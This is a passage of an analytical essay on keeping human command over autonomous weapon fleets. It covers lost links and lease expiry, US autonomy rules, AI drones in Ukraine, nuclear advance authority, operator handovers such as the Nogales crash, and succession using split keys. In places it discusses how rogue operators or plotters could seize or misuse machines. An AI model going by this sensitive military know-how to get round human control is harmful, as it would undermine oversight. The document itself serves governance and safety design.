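Local command carries a similar risk, because a disloyal officer could take over by cutting the link to headquarters. The machines should accept only local commanders whom the top authority named beforehand, and those commanders should have no authority beyond their existing grants.

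### Silence and revocation

A machine that loses contact cannot determine whether its commander is behind a hill, dead or dismissed, but a signed revocation establishes that the machine's authority has ended. If machines treated silence as a revocation, a jammer could disarm the fleet at once. But machines that treated a revocation as silence would go on to finish attacks that a dismissed commander had approved.

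A machine that receives a revocation should abandon any attack, even an approved one, and stay stopped if the link fails again. It should also pass the revocation to its neighbours by short-range radio, since they can check the signature themselves.

A machine may also receive nothing because its operator has sent nothing. Regular lease renewals resolve this ambiguity, since their absence indicates lost contact. But a machine should not react to the first renewal it misses. If each machine attempts a renewal every five minutes and one attempt in five fails, a commander's 200 machines will miss about 480 renewals an hour in total. Most of these gaps will end at the next attempt, and a machine that turned back each time would rarely finish a mission.

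### What US rules require

In its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, the US Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed so that, if communications failed or degraded, they could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced those rules and has no such clause. Its closest provision requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the commander's limits, such as those on time and place, to end the attack or get more input from the operator. Without a link, it can only end the attack. A weapon that is still within its limits may continue without contact. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, interprets this provision as ruling out weapons with no limits on time and area. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that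 the directive requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave as required, where the old one said "ensure".

The missing clause makes little difference to semi-autonomous weapons, which by definition attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets when the link fails counts as autonomous. It generally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this for urgent military need.

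Lost contact is a bigger problem for defensive weapons that a person supervises. Scharre explains that the 2012 rules exempted these weapons from senior review only if people were on site, where they could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 directive also exempts some with nobody nearby, such as those defending an unmanned ship. If the link to such a weapon fails, nobody is supervising it. The directive defines supervised weapons as ones that operators can stop before the weapons do unacceptable damage, even after a failure, and it lists jamming as a cause of failure. It does not explain how an operator could stop a weapon without a link.

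The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive, but Senator Adam Schiff wants to put the rule into law instead. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June. It would bring back the lost-communications clause and extend it to autonomous weapons. An unmanned weapon without a working link would be allowed to select and attack only those individual targets, specific groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an authorised operator had already selected.

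The bill's wording on classes and types of target is ambiguous. Suppose an operator selects "tanks" and the link then fails. On one reading, the drone may attack any tank it finds, because an operator selected the class. On the other reading, each tank is also an individual target that nobody selected, so the drone may not attack it. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, but an army under pressure would probably argue for the first.

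The clause also has no exception for defence, so on the strict reading an unmanned boat that had lost its link could not shoot down a missile flying towards it. The bill does not define "degraded" communications either, although a link can be poor for hours without failing.

### How jamming encourages autonomy in Ukraine

Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes constant jamming and disrupted connections in Ukraine. A drone that went home whenever its link dropped would achieve little there. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) said a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank would have been impossible without AI guidance.

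This kind of guidance spread quickly. Trench Art, a newsletter about the war, reports that short-range explosive quadcopters began using it on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. Its article *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) says that by May 2026 one Ukrainian corps was sending so many Hornet drones to hunt Russian supply trucks, up to 160 kilometres behind the front, that the drones sometimes crossed paths.

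Most of these drones seem to finish approved tasks rather than choose new ones. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that such drones still relied on an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems do not typically find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. The Hornets may go further, since Trench Art describes them as hunting autonomously, but it is unclear how much their operators decide beforehand.

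Russia has probably gone further with the V2U, an attack drone it deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found no components for an operator's link, but enough computing power to run AI software, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. A drone without such a link is out of contact from takeoff, so nobody can recall it. V2Us have selected targets independently and coordinated in groups by recognising visual markings. CSIS thinks Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, and says it has kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties. Much of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, but a missing radio is easier to verify than a claim about software.

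Horowitz argues that the United States needs such autonomy for a possible war in the Pacific without reliable communications. He considers it compatible with human judgement because a commander still authorises the use of force and an operator launches the weapon, as happens now with some air-to-air missiles that nobody can overrule after launch. The argument is convincing for a short flight. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be at most one kilometre away a minute after the operator sees it, but after an hour it could be 60 kilometres away, among different people. The operator would then have had little basis at launch for judging what the drone was about to hit.

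The war therefore provides good evidence for letting machines finish recently approved attacks despite jamming. The evidence for letting them choose their own targets is much weaker. This also helps in battle, but the published accounts do not show how often the drones choose wrongly.

### Advance authority in nuclear forces

Nuclear planners faced this problem early, because a first strike might kill the leaders who would have to order retaliation. The American, British and Soviet governments each prepared for it differently.

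In 1957 President Eisenhower approved advance authority for certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons, and detailed instructions were in place by 1959. Declassified papers show that the instructions applied when an attack left no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own if communications failed. President Johnson nevertheless approved revised instructions in 1964.

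How far down the authority went is less certain. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied the Pacific forces as an analyst in those years, later wrote that commanders there had passed it on to subordinates who were often out of radio contact. If he was right, ordinary radio trouble regularly met one of the conditions for using that authority.

A new British prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine that carries nuclear missiles. These "letters of last resort" tell the captain what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the British government. The contents are secret, and officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The historian Peter Hennessy has described the likely options as retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the captain, and joining an allied navy. Captains reportedly first check for signs that Britain still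 exists, including whether BBC Radio 4 is on the air, but the government has not confirmed this.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985. Most public knowledge of it comes from former Soviet officers, especially Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*. By their account, leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether the links to the high command still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the missile force.

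Accounts disagree mainly about whether Perimeter needed those officers. Some describe a machine that could retaliate by itself, but Yarynich and Hoffman say the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in operation, but how it works now is secret.

All three arrangements, as described, require evidence of an attack as well as silence. Suppose links fail 1,000 times for ordinary reasons for every time an attack cuts them. Then an attack causes only about one silence in 1,000. If sensors detect 99% of attacks and give a false alarm in one ordinary failure out of 10,000, an attack they report while the links are dead has about a 91% chance of being real.

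The other 9% is far too high a risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The risk could be even higher, since an earthquake might both cut the cables and set off the seismic sensors. This is a strong argument for leaving the last step to people, who can look for other explanations.

### Forces that stop and forces that nobody can stop

A force that stops when its leader is cut off gives an enemy a reason to kill the leader or jam the link. Letting the force carry on removes that reason, but then nobody can recall it after a ceasefire or a mistake. Yarynich saw a further advantage in guaranteed retaliation, because leaders need not rush to fire on a doubtful warning. Similarly, a commander whose machines can defend themselves without a link has less reason to attack at the first sign of jamming.

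Machines that carry on after losing contact might also follow a deposed leader's last orders for days because news of the change has not reached them. The British custom of destroying a prime minister's letters of last resort when they leave office suggests a good rule, that advance authority should end with the term of the person who gave it. For machines without a link, only an expiry time can enforce this rule.

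The choice is easier for a drone fleet than for a nuclear force because a fleet can treat defence and attack differently. After losing contact, it can keep shooting down incoming missiles for hours, while its authority to attack ends within minutes.

### 200 machines out of contact for an hour

Suppose jamming cuts a commander off from 200 machines at a distant front from 2 pm to 3 pm. Each carries one missile and last renewed its 30-minute lease between 1.55 and 2.00, so the weapons will lock between 2.25 and 2.30. Forty machines are flying towards targets that an operator has just approved, 30 are protecting a bridge from missiles and drones, and the other 130 are surveying.

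If all 200 return at once, the enemy clears the area and can attack the bridge. If the 40 finish their attacks, and 5% of the targets have changed so that the operator would have called off the attack, two attacks will be wrong. If the 130 surveying machines also choose targets before their weapons lock, and 5% of their choices are wrong, the expected number of wrong attacks rises to eight or nine. A fault in the machines' shared software could make that number far higher.

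The commander would do better with a plan that varies by task:

1. **Attacks.** The 40 machines may finish their approved attacks until 2.10, if each target still looks the same and has moved no more than a kilometre. No machine starts a new attack without a person's approval.
2. **Surveys.** The 130 machines keep surveying and store their pictures. They go home in small groups when their batteries run low, by routes that do not lead the enemy straight to the base.
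3. **Defence.** The 30 machines at the bridge have a separate two-hour lease that covers only incoming missiles and small drones. It excludes crewed aircraft, because Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet by mistake in 2003.
4. **Local command.** An officer named beforehand may take over by short-range radio. This officer can order any machine to hold or return, but can approve new targets only within existing grants and before the leases expire.
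5. **Reconnection.** At 3 pm each machine first receives any revocations and the current epoch number, then sends its records. Only then can a renewal unlock its weapon.

The HALO Act would permit the 40 attacks but, read strictly, not the defence of the bridge. Congress could fix this with an exception for incoming missiles and drones.

The plan still has a military drawback, because a jammer can stop most new attacks from 2 pm onwards. An army that could not accept this might let operators approve a short search in advance, for example for any tank in a small area they had just checked for civilians. That approval should expire after perhaps ten minutes, since civilians could enter the area.

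The rules should be stricter near the capital. Once armed machines there confirm they have lost contact, they should break off even approved attacks, lock their offensive weapons and land at sites away from government buildings. Otherwise a plotter could send them to the legislature with an approved task and then jam any order to recall them.

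## Handing control from one operator to the next

Machines change operators even if they never lose contact. The example fleet always has 50 operators on duty, so with eight-hour shifts there are 150 handovers a day, and each of the 1,000 machines gets a new operator three times a day. If one in 1,000 of these 3,000 transfers goes wrong, three machines a day end up with the wrong operator or none. Both operators can prepare for a handover because it is planned, unlike the sudden or disputed replacement of a commander.

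### One controller at a time

At every moment, each machine should have exactly one controller, the operator whose orders it will carry out. If the outgoing operator gives up control too early, the machine has no controller, and nobody answers a request about a doubtful target. If the incoming operator takes control too early, the machine has two controllers, who may give conflicting orders. For example, one may send a drone north around a village while the other sends it south over the houses.

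Operators can also be wrong about who is in control. Suppose a drone switches to the incoming operator at 2 pm, but that operator expects the switch at 2.10. The drone has a controller, but for ten minutes nobody is directing it. A safe procedure has to keep both operators' beliefs in line with what the machine will actually do:

1. The outgoing operator briefs the incoming one on the purpose of the task, what the machines are doing, which approved attacks are unfinished and what is faulty. The incoming operator repeats the main points.
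2. The incoming operator matches the settings on the new control station to the machines' current ones.
3. The outgoing operator offers control of a list of machines, identified by serial number.
4. The incoming operator accepts the list.
5. Each machine switches controller in a single step and reports the change to both stations.
6. The outgoing operator checks that every machine on the list has reported, and only then releases them and leaves.

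The outgoing operator stays in control until the machine switches to the incoming operator. The machine has to confirm the switch because messages between the two operators' stations can get lost. If the incoming operator accepts the handover but the acceptance never arrives, the outgoing operator thinks the offer is still open, while the incoming operator thinks the handover is under way.

The one-controller rule applies only to directing a machine. Both operators should be able to halt it for a few minutes after the switch, because the outgoing operator may spot an ambulance near the target just after giving up control. If an attack is seconds away, the outgoing operator should finish it or call it off before offering control.

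### The crash near Nogales

Failure to match the settings caused a large drone to crash in Arizona. The Predator B, which belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, came down near Nogales at about 3.50 am on 25 April 2006, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, traced the crash to a transfer of control between two consoles in the same room.

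The pilot flew the aircraft from one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the other. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), one lever had a different function on each. On the console controlling the aircraft, the lever's middle position cut off fuel to the engine. On the camera console, the middle position locked the iris, and the lever was usually in that position.

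The pilot took over from a colleague at 3 am after a briefing he described as normal. Soon afterwards his console froze, so he moved to the camera console and transferred control to it. The lever there was still in the middle, and the transfer shut down the engine. The data log shows the transfer at 3:32:57 and an engine-failure warning four seconds later.

Several checks should have prevented this:

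- The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before the transfer. He told investigators he was in a "hurry" and did not use it.
- The checklist also called for a pilot in each seat, and the agency's procedures had a technician act as co-pilot. A technician was there but did not take that role.
- The pilot had permission to fly only with an instructor in the room. The instructor was in a hangar across the ramp.
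- The pilot had not completed the training exercises on handovers. Most of his experience with drones was on an earlier model that had no such lever.

The pilot then failed to recognise what had happened. The console used the same warning tone for every fault, and the technician took it for a lost satellite link. The pilot wrongly thought the second console had frozen too. The crew cut the radio link so that the aircraft would fly its automatic lost-link route, but without an engine it sank too low for them to regain contact. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. A Coast Guard crew had done so in July 2004, after cutting off the fuel to a similar aircraft in the same way.

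The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 of them to Customs and Border Protection. It wanted the manufacturer to make accidental engine shutdowns impossible and add clear warnings for urgent faults. It also wanted better emergency training, a backup pilot within reach, and recordings of pilots' conversations. Software proposed after the crash would block a transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess it because Customs and Border Protection and the manufacturer had not released the details.

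Blocking a transfer when the settings don't match seems the best remedy, because it works even when the pilot is in a hurry. The check should compare the new console's settings with what the aircraft is actually doing, since the old console may be frozen. In a fleet, each machine could refuse any transfer that would change its engine, weapon or route settings unless the incoming operator confirmed the change.

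### What the briefing has to include

A new operator also inherits settings that the levers don't show. A good briefing would cover these settings and any recent console faults. On the Nogales flight, the pilot who set up the mission had programmed an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, although the procedure called for 15,000. The NTSB found that pilots did not know what path the aircraft would take if it lost its link. The consoles had also frozen nine times in three months, twice just before this flight.

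Leaving unfinished work out of a handover is even more dangerous. In July 1988, the day shift on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift, apparently unaware of this, started the pump. The leak and fires that followed killed 167 people.

The best numbers on handovers come from hospitals. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues (2014) followed 10,740 admissions at nine North American hospitals, before and after junior doctors in children's medicine learned a standard way to hand over patients. The outgoing doctor covered how ill each patient was, what remained to be done and what might go wrong, and the receiving doctor had to summarise it back. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients from 4.7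 to 3.3. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals may explain part of the fall. A drone operator's work is very different, but the result is a good reason to use a fixed format and have the incoming operator repeat the main points.

The spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after the change. At that rate, briefing an operator on 20 machines would take 50 minutes. The outgoing operator should instead describe the group's task once and discuss only the exceptions. If 17 of the 20 machines are surveying a valley as planned, most of the briefing should be about the other three.

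Another option is to hand over five machines at a time, so that a mistake affects only five. But the two operators then share the swarm for longer and have to coordinate, which added to the commanders' work in the OFFSET trials.

### NATO's levels of control

Stations made by different companies or owned by different armies can exchange control only if they use the same messages. STANAG 4586 is NATO's standard for these messages. In a draft of its third edition, NATO grades what a control station may do with an unmanned aircraft:

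| Level | What the station can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the aircraft's sensor data indirectly |
| 2 | Receive sensor data directly from the aircraft |
| 3 | Control and monitor the payload, such as a camera or weapon |
| 4 | Control and monitor the aircraft, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control and monitor launch and recovery |

The levels are independent, so a station with level 4 does not automatically control the camera or the weapon. One station can fly the aircraft while another operates its payload, so the one-controller rule applies separately to the aircraft and to each payload. A station can also have permission to monitor only, which would let an incoming operator watch the aircraft before taking control.

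A station can request control, relinquish it or override the current holder. If one station has control and a second requests it, the aircraft, or the software module that translates messages for it, must deny the request unless the second station uses an override. The holder keeps control until it relinquishes control, disconnects or is overridden. An override fails if the holder is also asserting one. A station that controls the aircraft can also take over a payload by requesting it.

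Denying requests by default protects well against two controllers having the same aircraft at once. It protects less well against periods when no one has control, because a holder can apparently relinquish control before anyone else has taken it. The override is necessary when a station fails, but it also lets a rogue station seize an aircraft if that station is authorised to connect. The standard does not specify how skilled operators must be or how armies should organise a transfer, so each army must write its own rules. NATO (2017) has since issued a newer edition of the standard.

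### Epoch numbers and 20 machines

Checking which station sent an order does not always show that the order is out of date. Suppose station A passes control to station B for ten minutes and then takes it back. An order that A sent before the handover may be delayed at a relay and arrive after A has regained control. It would pass the check because it comes from the right station, but A's operator may have forgotten about it.

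An epoch number solves this problem. The commander's station raises the number at each handover and signs a certificate containing the new number and the new operator's name. Every order carries the number in force when the operator sent it. A machine stores the highest number it has seen in a valid certificate and rejects any order with a lower one.

Suppose 20 machines change operators at 2 pm, and the number rises from 7 to 8. Three of the machines lost contact behind a ridge at 1.58, just after renewing their 15-minute leases.

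| Time | The 17 machines in contact | The three out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 pm | Obey orders stamped 7 | Would obey orders stamped 7 |
| 2 pm | Store the number 8, report it and reject orders stamped 7 | Would still obey orders stamped 7 |
| 2.06 | Obey orders stamped 8 | One regains contact, stores the number 8 and joins the 17 |
| 2.13 | Obey orders stamped 8 | The other two lock their weapons because their leases have run out |

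Until 2.13, the incoming operator has to assume that any machine still out of contact is carrying out the outgoing operator's last orders. If friendly soldiers reach one of the targets at 2.05, the incoming operator can call off only the 17 machines in contact. If the lead machine is one of the three out of contact, it may keep assigning tasks under number 7. The 17 will ignore those tasks and need a new lead, but the other two machines out of contact may carry them out.

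The outgoing operator should therefore stay on duty until every missing machine has reported the new number or its lease has expired. If the outgoing operator's station regains contact with one first, it should send only the new certificate or an order to halt or return. The machine cannot enforce that limit, because it has not yet received the number 8. A disloyal operator could therefore misuse the three machines for up to 13 minutes. The commander also has to withdraw any grants that the outgoing operator passed on.

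After 2.13 the incoming operator is responsible for the two machines still missing but cannot direct them. The one-controller rule then holds formally but not in practice, and the machines follow their lost-contact plan.

Each operator's group needs its own counter. If the whole fleet shared one, it would rise 150 times a day, and each rise would make machines reject orders from the other 49 operators until their stations received the new number. Only one source should issue the numbers for each group. If two people issued the number 8 to different operators, some machines might follow one operator and some the other.

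### Handing machines to an ally

INTERACT, a European project on common standards for unmanned systems, ran a small tabletop simulation with live players. The exercise included handing machines from one control station to another, even to an allied nation's station, according to Defence Industry. Fraunhofer IOSB, a German research institute, describes the project's proposal for a standard station that could control several machines and hand them to other stations. A tabletop simulation can show that a transfer is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often transfers would fail when links are jammed and operators are tired.

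An ally's operator does not answer to the owner's top authority, but the owner could lend it machines by issuing a temporary grant. The machines would stay in the owner's fleet, and the ally's control would end when the grant expired. Under the narrowing rule, the owner's restrictions would still apply during the loan, and the ally could add its own.

### What an inspector should look for

An inspector needs the logs from both control stations and from the machines, because each station's log may look correct by itself. Four faults matter most:

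| Fault | Evidence in the records |
|---|---|
| Gap | The outgoing station released a machine before the machine reported a new controller |
| Overlap | A machine carried out orders from two operators during the same period, or obeyed number 7 after reporting number 8 |
| Unacknowledged transfer | The outgoing operator offered 20 machines, but only 17 reported the change |
| Unknown task | A machine had a task at the time of the handover that does not appear in the briefing notes |

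Small apparent gaps and overlaps may come from differences between the stations' clocks. If two stations' clocks differ by three seconds, an apparent overlap of two seconds is not evidence of a real one. The epoch numbers are better evidence of the sequence of events, because a machine's log shows which number it held when it accepted each command.

Tasks the incoming operator does not know about are the hardest to find, because the briefing notes may list a task that nobody explained. Warning signs include an operator accepting 20 machines within seconds of starting a shift, or never opening a machine's task list until something goes wrong. Recordings of the briefings would help show which tasks were explained. At Nogales, the data log timed the transfer to the second, but conversations in the control station were not recorded, so the pilot's own account is the only evidence that the 3 am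 briefing was normal.

Checking a sample is not enough for the other three faults. As with the 300 test orders for refusal software, even if 300 sampled transfers had no faults, the true fault rate could still be nearly 1%, or almost 30 bad transfers a day. Software can compare all the logs every day, and the inspector can then investigate the transfers that don't match.

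## Replacing a commander who dies, is removed or is disputed

In a planned handover, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one and stays until every machine has switched to the new commander. A dead commander can do neither, and a dismissed one may try to keep control of the machines.

Replacing one of the five commanders in the example fleet is fairly simple, because the top authority can revoke the old grant and sign a new one. The top authority is harder to replace, since nobody in the chain of command can appoint a successor. Somebody outside the chain has to establish whether the post is vacant and who should fill it, and the machines need a way to check the answers.

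### Death, removal and rival claims

| Case | What somebody has to establish | Who should establish it | What the machines receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder is dead or incapable | That the holder has died or cannot make decisions | Doctors, and officials who gain nothing from the change | A certificate naming a successor, or an acting one with an end date |
| The holder resists a lawful removal | That the right body removed the holder by the right procedure | The legislature or court that the constitution names | A revocation of the old key, then a certificate for the successor |
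| Two people claim the office | Which claim is valid in law | A court or an election authority | No new leader's key until there is a decision |

The certificate would contain the successor's public key and a higher epoch number, from a counter that rises only when the top authority changes. Machines that accept it would reject any later order from the previous commander. To check the certificate when the previous commander is dead or hostile, the machines must leave the factory with a separate succession key used only to verify such certificates.

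Death is usually easy to confirm, but incapacity is harder because it may be temporary and the leader may deny it. In July 1985 President Reagan transferred his powers to Vice President George Bush before cancer surgery, and nobody had a test for when he could take them back. Fred Fielding, Reagan's White House counsel, recalled in a 2004 oral history that he and a doctor agreed to test Reagan by having him read and discuss the letter reclaiming his powers. Reagan squinted at the letter for so long that his visitors suggested returning the next day, but he then explained that he needed his glasses.

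A leader who denies having lost authority can keep the question open for weeks. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The 25th Amendment* reprints the US rules on incapacity. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare the president incapable, and the vice president then takes over immediately. If the president writes to Congress to deny it, the vice president and a cabinet majority have four days to object. Congress then has up to 48 hours to assemble and 21 days to decide, and only a two-thirds vote of both houses keeps the president out. The dispute can last 27 days, and the wording leaves some doubt about who holds power during the first four days. A fleet of autonomous machines needs a rule that names one person, or a caretaker, for every hour of a dispute.

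The rules must also cover the grants the old leader made. If the leader has died, the commanders' grants should stay in force until the successor confirms or replaces them, since otherwise one death would disarm all 1,000 machines. If the leader has resisted a lawful removal, some commanders may be accomplices, so the commanders' authority to attack should lapse until the successor signs it again.

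### The shooting of President Reagan

At about 2.30 pm on 30 March 1981, a gunman wounded President Reagan outside a Washington hotel. Vice President Bush was flying over Texas without a secure voice link. Cabinet members gathered in the White House Situation Room, where Richard Allen, the national security adviser, recorded their conversation. The Hoover Institution (2001) published his selection from the tapes.

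At about 3.30 pm Edwin Meese, an adviser, phoned from the hospital to confirm that "national command authority" lay with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger while Bush was absent. Secretary of State Alexander Haig nevertheless told the others in the room that "the helm is right here", in his own chair, until Bush arrived. He said this was the constitutional position, although three people came before him in the line of succession. The others knew he was wrong but avoided arguing with him.

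Haig then told reporters that no alert measures were necessary or contemplated. According to CBS News' *The Day Reagan Was Shot* (2001), Weinberger had ordered pilots into their nuclear bombers to save about four minutes if the shooting was part of a Soviet attack, and they were climbing in as Haig spoke. When Weinberger later said he held command authority, Haig told him to read the Constitution.

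Haig told CBS News that he had been talking only about who was running the government that afternoon, not about who would succeed Reagan. That does not settle who could give military orders, because the line of succession to the presidency differed from the arrangements for military command. Each man relied on the one that favoured him. In 2004, Fielding still declined to discuss the command arrangements because they were classified. A fleet should have one list for both succession to office and command, and everyone on it should know its contents.

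Bush and the cabinet could have ended the confusion by making him acting president under the 25th Amendment. Sunstein, then a young Justice Department lawyer, typed out papers for this on a manual typewriter, along with a version for Reagan to sign. DocsTeach, a teaching site run by the US National Archives, holds a transfer letter that Reagan never signed. Fielding gives several reasons why nobody used the amendment:

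- With Bush away, the cabinet would probably have had to vote on it.
- People in the Situation Room did not realise how close Reagan was to death.
- A transfer of power might have caused alarm while nobody knew whether the gunman had acted alone.

For several hours, therefore, an unconscious man held the powers of the presidency.

The equipment for ordering a nuclear strike was also scattered. A military aide carries the "football", a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment, and the president carries a card of codes that prove his identity. Burr's *Presidents and the 'Nuclear Football'* (2025) reports that Reagan's motorcade left the aide at the hotel and that the card turned up later in a shoe. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the "Football" That Follows the President Everywhere* says the card was in a hospital plastic bag. By another account, the FBI took it as evidence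 and kept it for two days. Allen fetched a duplicate football and kept it with him all afternoon. Bush had a third football on his plane, according to a press report in the files of the Reagan Library.

Haig and Weinberger were arguing over command, but neither seems to have had a football. If American forces had obeyed whoever held the equipment, Allen could have commanded them, although he was not in the line of succession. Chase Untermeyer, an aide on Bush's plane, recalls in *A Personal Look at the Day Reagan Was Shot* that he asked Bush about the risk to the country, and Bush replied that it was "no different than when the President is in the air". That seems too optimistic, because the plane had no secure voice link.

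Allen and Fielding both thought the group worked well overall. But the Soviet Union did not attack, so events never tested whose order the bomber crews would have followed.

### Choosing the successor

A ranked list is the simplest way to choose a successor, and it works within minutes if everyone agrees that the post is vacant. But the list does not establish whether the post is vacant, and the next person on the list gains by claiming that it is. A leader can also fill the list with relatives, and the person next in line may not be ready. As vice president, Lyndon Johnson had sent back the nuclear football that President Kennedy's aides offered him. After Kennedy's assassination in 1963, an aide had to brief Johnson on it during the flight to Washington, Burr reports.

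A state can also give top authority to an office rather than a named person. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) explains that European monarchies adopted this idea centuries ago. "The Monarch" outlived each individual king, which is why people could cry "the king is dead, long live the king". In a fleet, commanders would keep the authority granted to them when the leader changes, because the office that granted it still exists.

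Someone who seizes an office's building and computers may appear to hold the office. The office's key should therefore be used only to sign certificates for a named person, and each certificate should expire when that person's term ends. A leader who lost an election would then lose command of the machines on a known date, without anyone having to revoke it. So would a leader who cancelled the election, unless someone else agreed to sign an extension.

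Splitting the power to sign among several custodians makes such persuasion harder. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret number. The secret is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each custodian holds a different point on that line. Any two custodians can work out the line from their points and find the secret, but one custodian alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

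A scheme that requires three custodians can use a curve that takes three points to determine. If the secret is 7, the curve could be y = x² + 2x + 7. Custodians 1 to 5 receive the values of y at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7, and every other group of three has a similar formula. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that any two custodians' values reveal nothing about the secret.

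Split keys have weaknesses of their own:

- When three custodians combine their shares, the whole key exists on one computer, and whoever controls that computer can go on appointing leaders.
- Three retired custodians could combine their old shares, so the state has to create a new key, and teach the machines to reject the old one, if too many shares may have leaked.
- The recovered key leaves no record of which custodians took part.
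- If three of the five die together, nobody can recover the key.

To appoint a leader, it is probably better to give each custodian their own complete key and have the machines require three signatures. Nobody then has to assemble a key from shares, and the signatures show who approved the successor. Shamir's scheme is more useful for storing a backup. Either way, the custodians who appoint a leader should be different people from those who can revoke one. Otherwise three corrupt custodians could replace a lawful leader with their own.

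Command could instead pass automatically to a deputy if the leader goes silent, which requires no custodians. The leader might send a signed message every day, and the deputy would take over if none arrived for 48 hours. This would work even after an attack that killed everyone who could confirm the leader's death. But anyone who can isolate a living leader can also trigger the transfer. In August 1991, plotters in the Soviet Union cut the phone lines to Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea and announced that he was ill, and Vice President Gennady Yanayev claimed his powers. The coup collapsed after about three days. By then, command of any machines that followed a 48-hour rule would have passed to Yanayev.

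Plotters could block a living leader's daily messages, or keep sending them after the leader is dead or captured. Silence and valid messages are therefore both weak evidence of whether the leader is alive and free. Silence should only start an inquiry, in which custodians try to see the leader in person, away from the guards. The machines would continue their existing defensive tasks in the meantime.

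### Two claimants and five custodians

Suppose a president's term ends at noon and two candidates, A and B, both claim to have won. The old president's certificate expires. Any three of the five custodians can sign a new certificate for a successor, but two sign for A, two sign for B, and the fifth refuses to sign until a court has ruled. Neither claimant has three signatures, so neither gains command of the fleet.

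Until the court rules, the fleet should run under the same caretaker limits that apply after a top authority is suspended. It continues existing defensive tasks, but gets no new grants and keeps armed machines away from the state's own cities. The caretaker cannot be a candidate for the post, and nobody may change the software or replace a custodian. The old president probably chose the commanders, so if B is the old president, commanders without these limits could decide the dispute in B's favour.

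Each claimant now needs only the fifth custodian's signature, which makes that custodian an obvious target for bribes and threats. It helps if the custodians' job is to certify the court's ruling rather than to choose the better leader. Once the court rules for A, the fifth custodian's signature completes the certificate, even if B's two supporters still refuse to sign.

The fifth custodian could do more damage by signing for both claimants. Each would then have three valid signatures, and the fleet might split, with each machine following whichever certificate reached it first. Any two groups of k people chosen from n share at least 2k − n members. If three of the five custodians must sign, two groups may share only one person, so one dishonest custodian is enough to split the fleet. If four must sign, any two groups share at least three people, so three would have to cheat, but any two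 custodians could block a successor.

Another remedy is to keep the threshold at three and give each custodian a chip that will sign only one name for each epoch number. If the vote failed, a court could open a new vote under a higher number, and machines that received certificates from both votes would obey the certificate with the higher number.

A few weeks' delay does little harm in peacetime but could be disastrous in war. If a fleet that normally makes 20 attacks a day suspends them all during a deadlock, it would miss 60 attacks in three days and 540 in 27 days, the longest that the 25th Amendment allows. Foreign rivals may also exploit the dispute. When nine-year-old Henry III inherited the English throne in 1216, his regent had to fight a civil war in which the French crown prince tried to take the throne, according to OUPblog.

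Custodians who disagree about who should lead may still agree on how to fight the enemy, so three of the five, acting on military advice, could approve attacks while the dispute continued. Approving each target separately would be too slow, so they could approve a day's attacks on named types of target in one part of the front. This power should exclude the state's own territory and end when a successor takes over, because custodians who enjoyed it might otherwise prolong the deadlock.

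### The crown-prince problem

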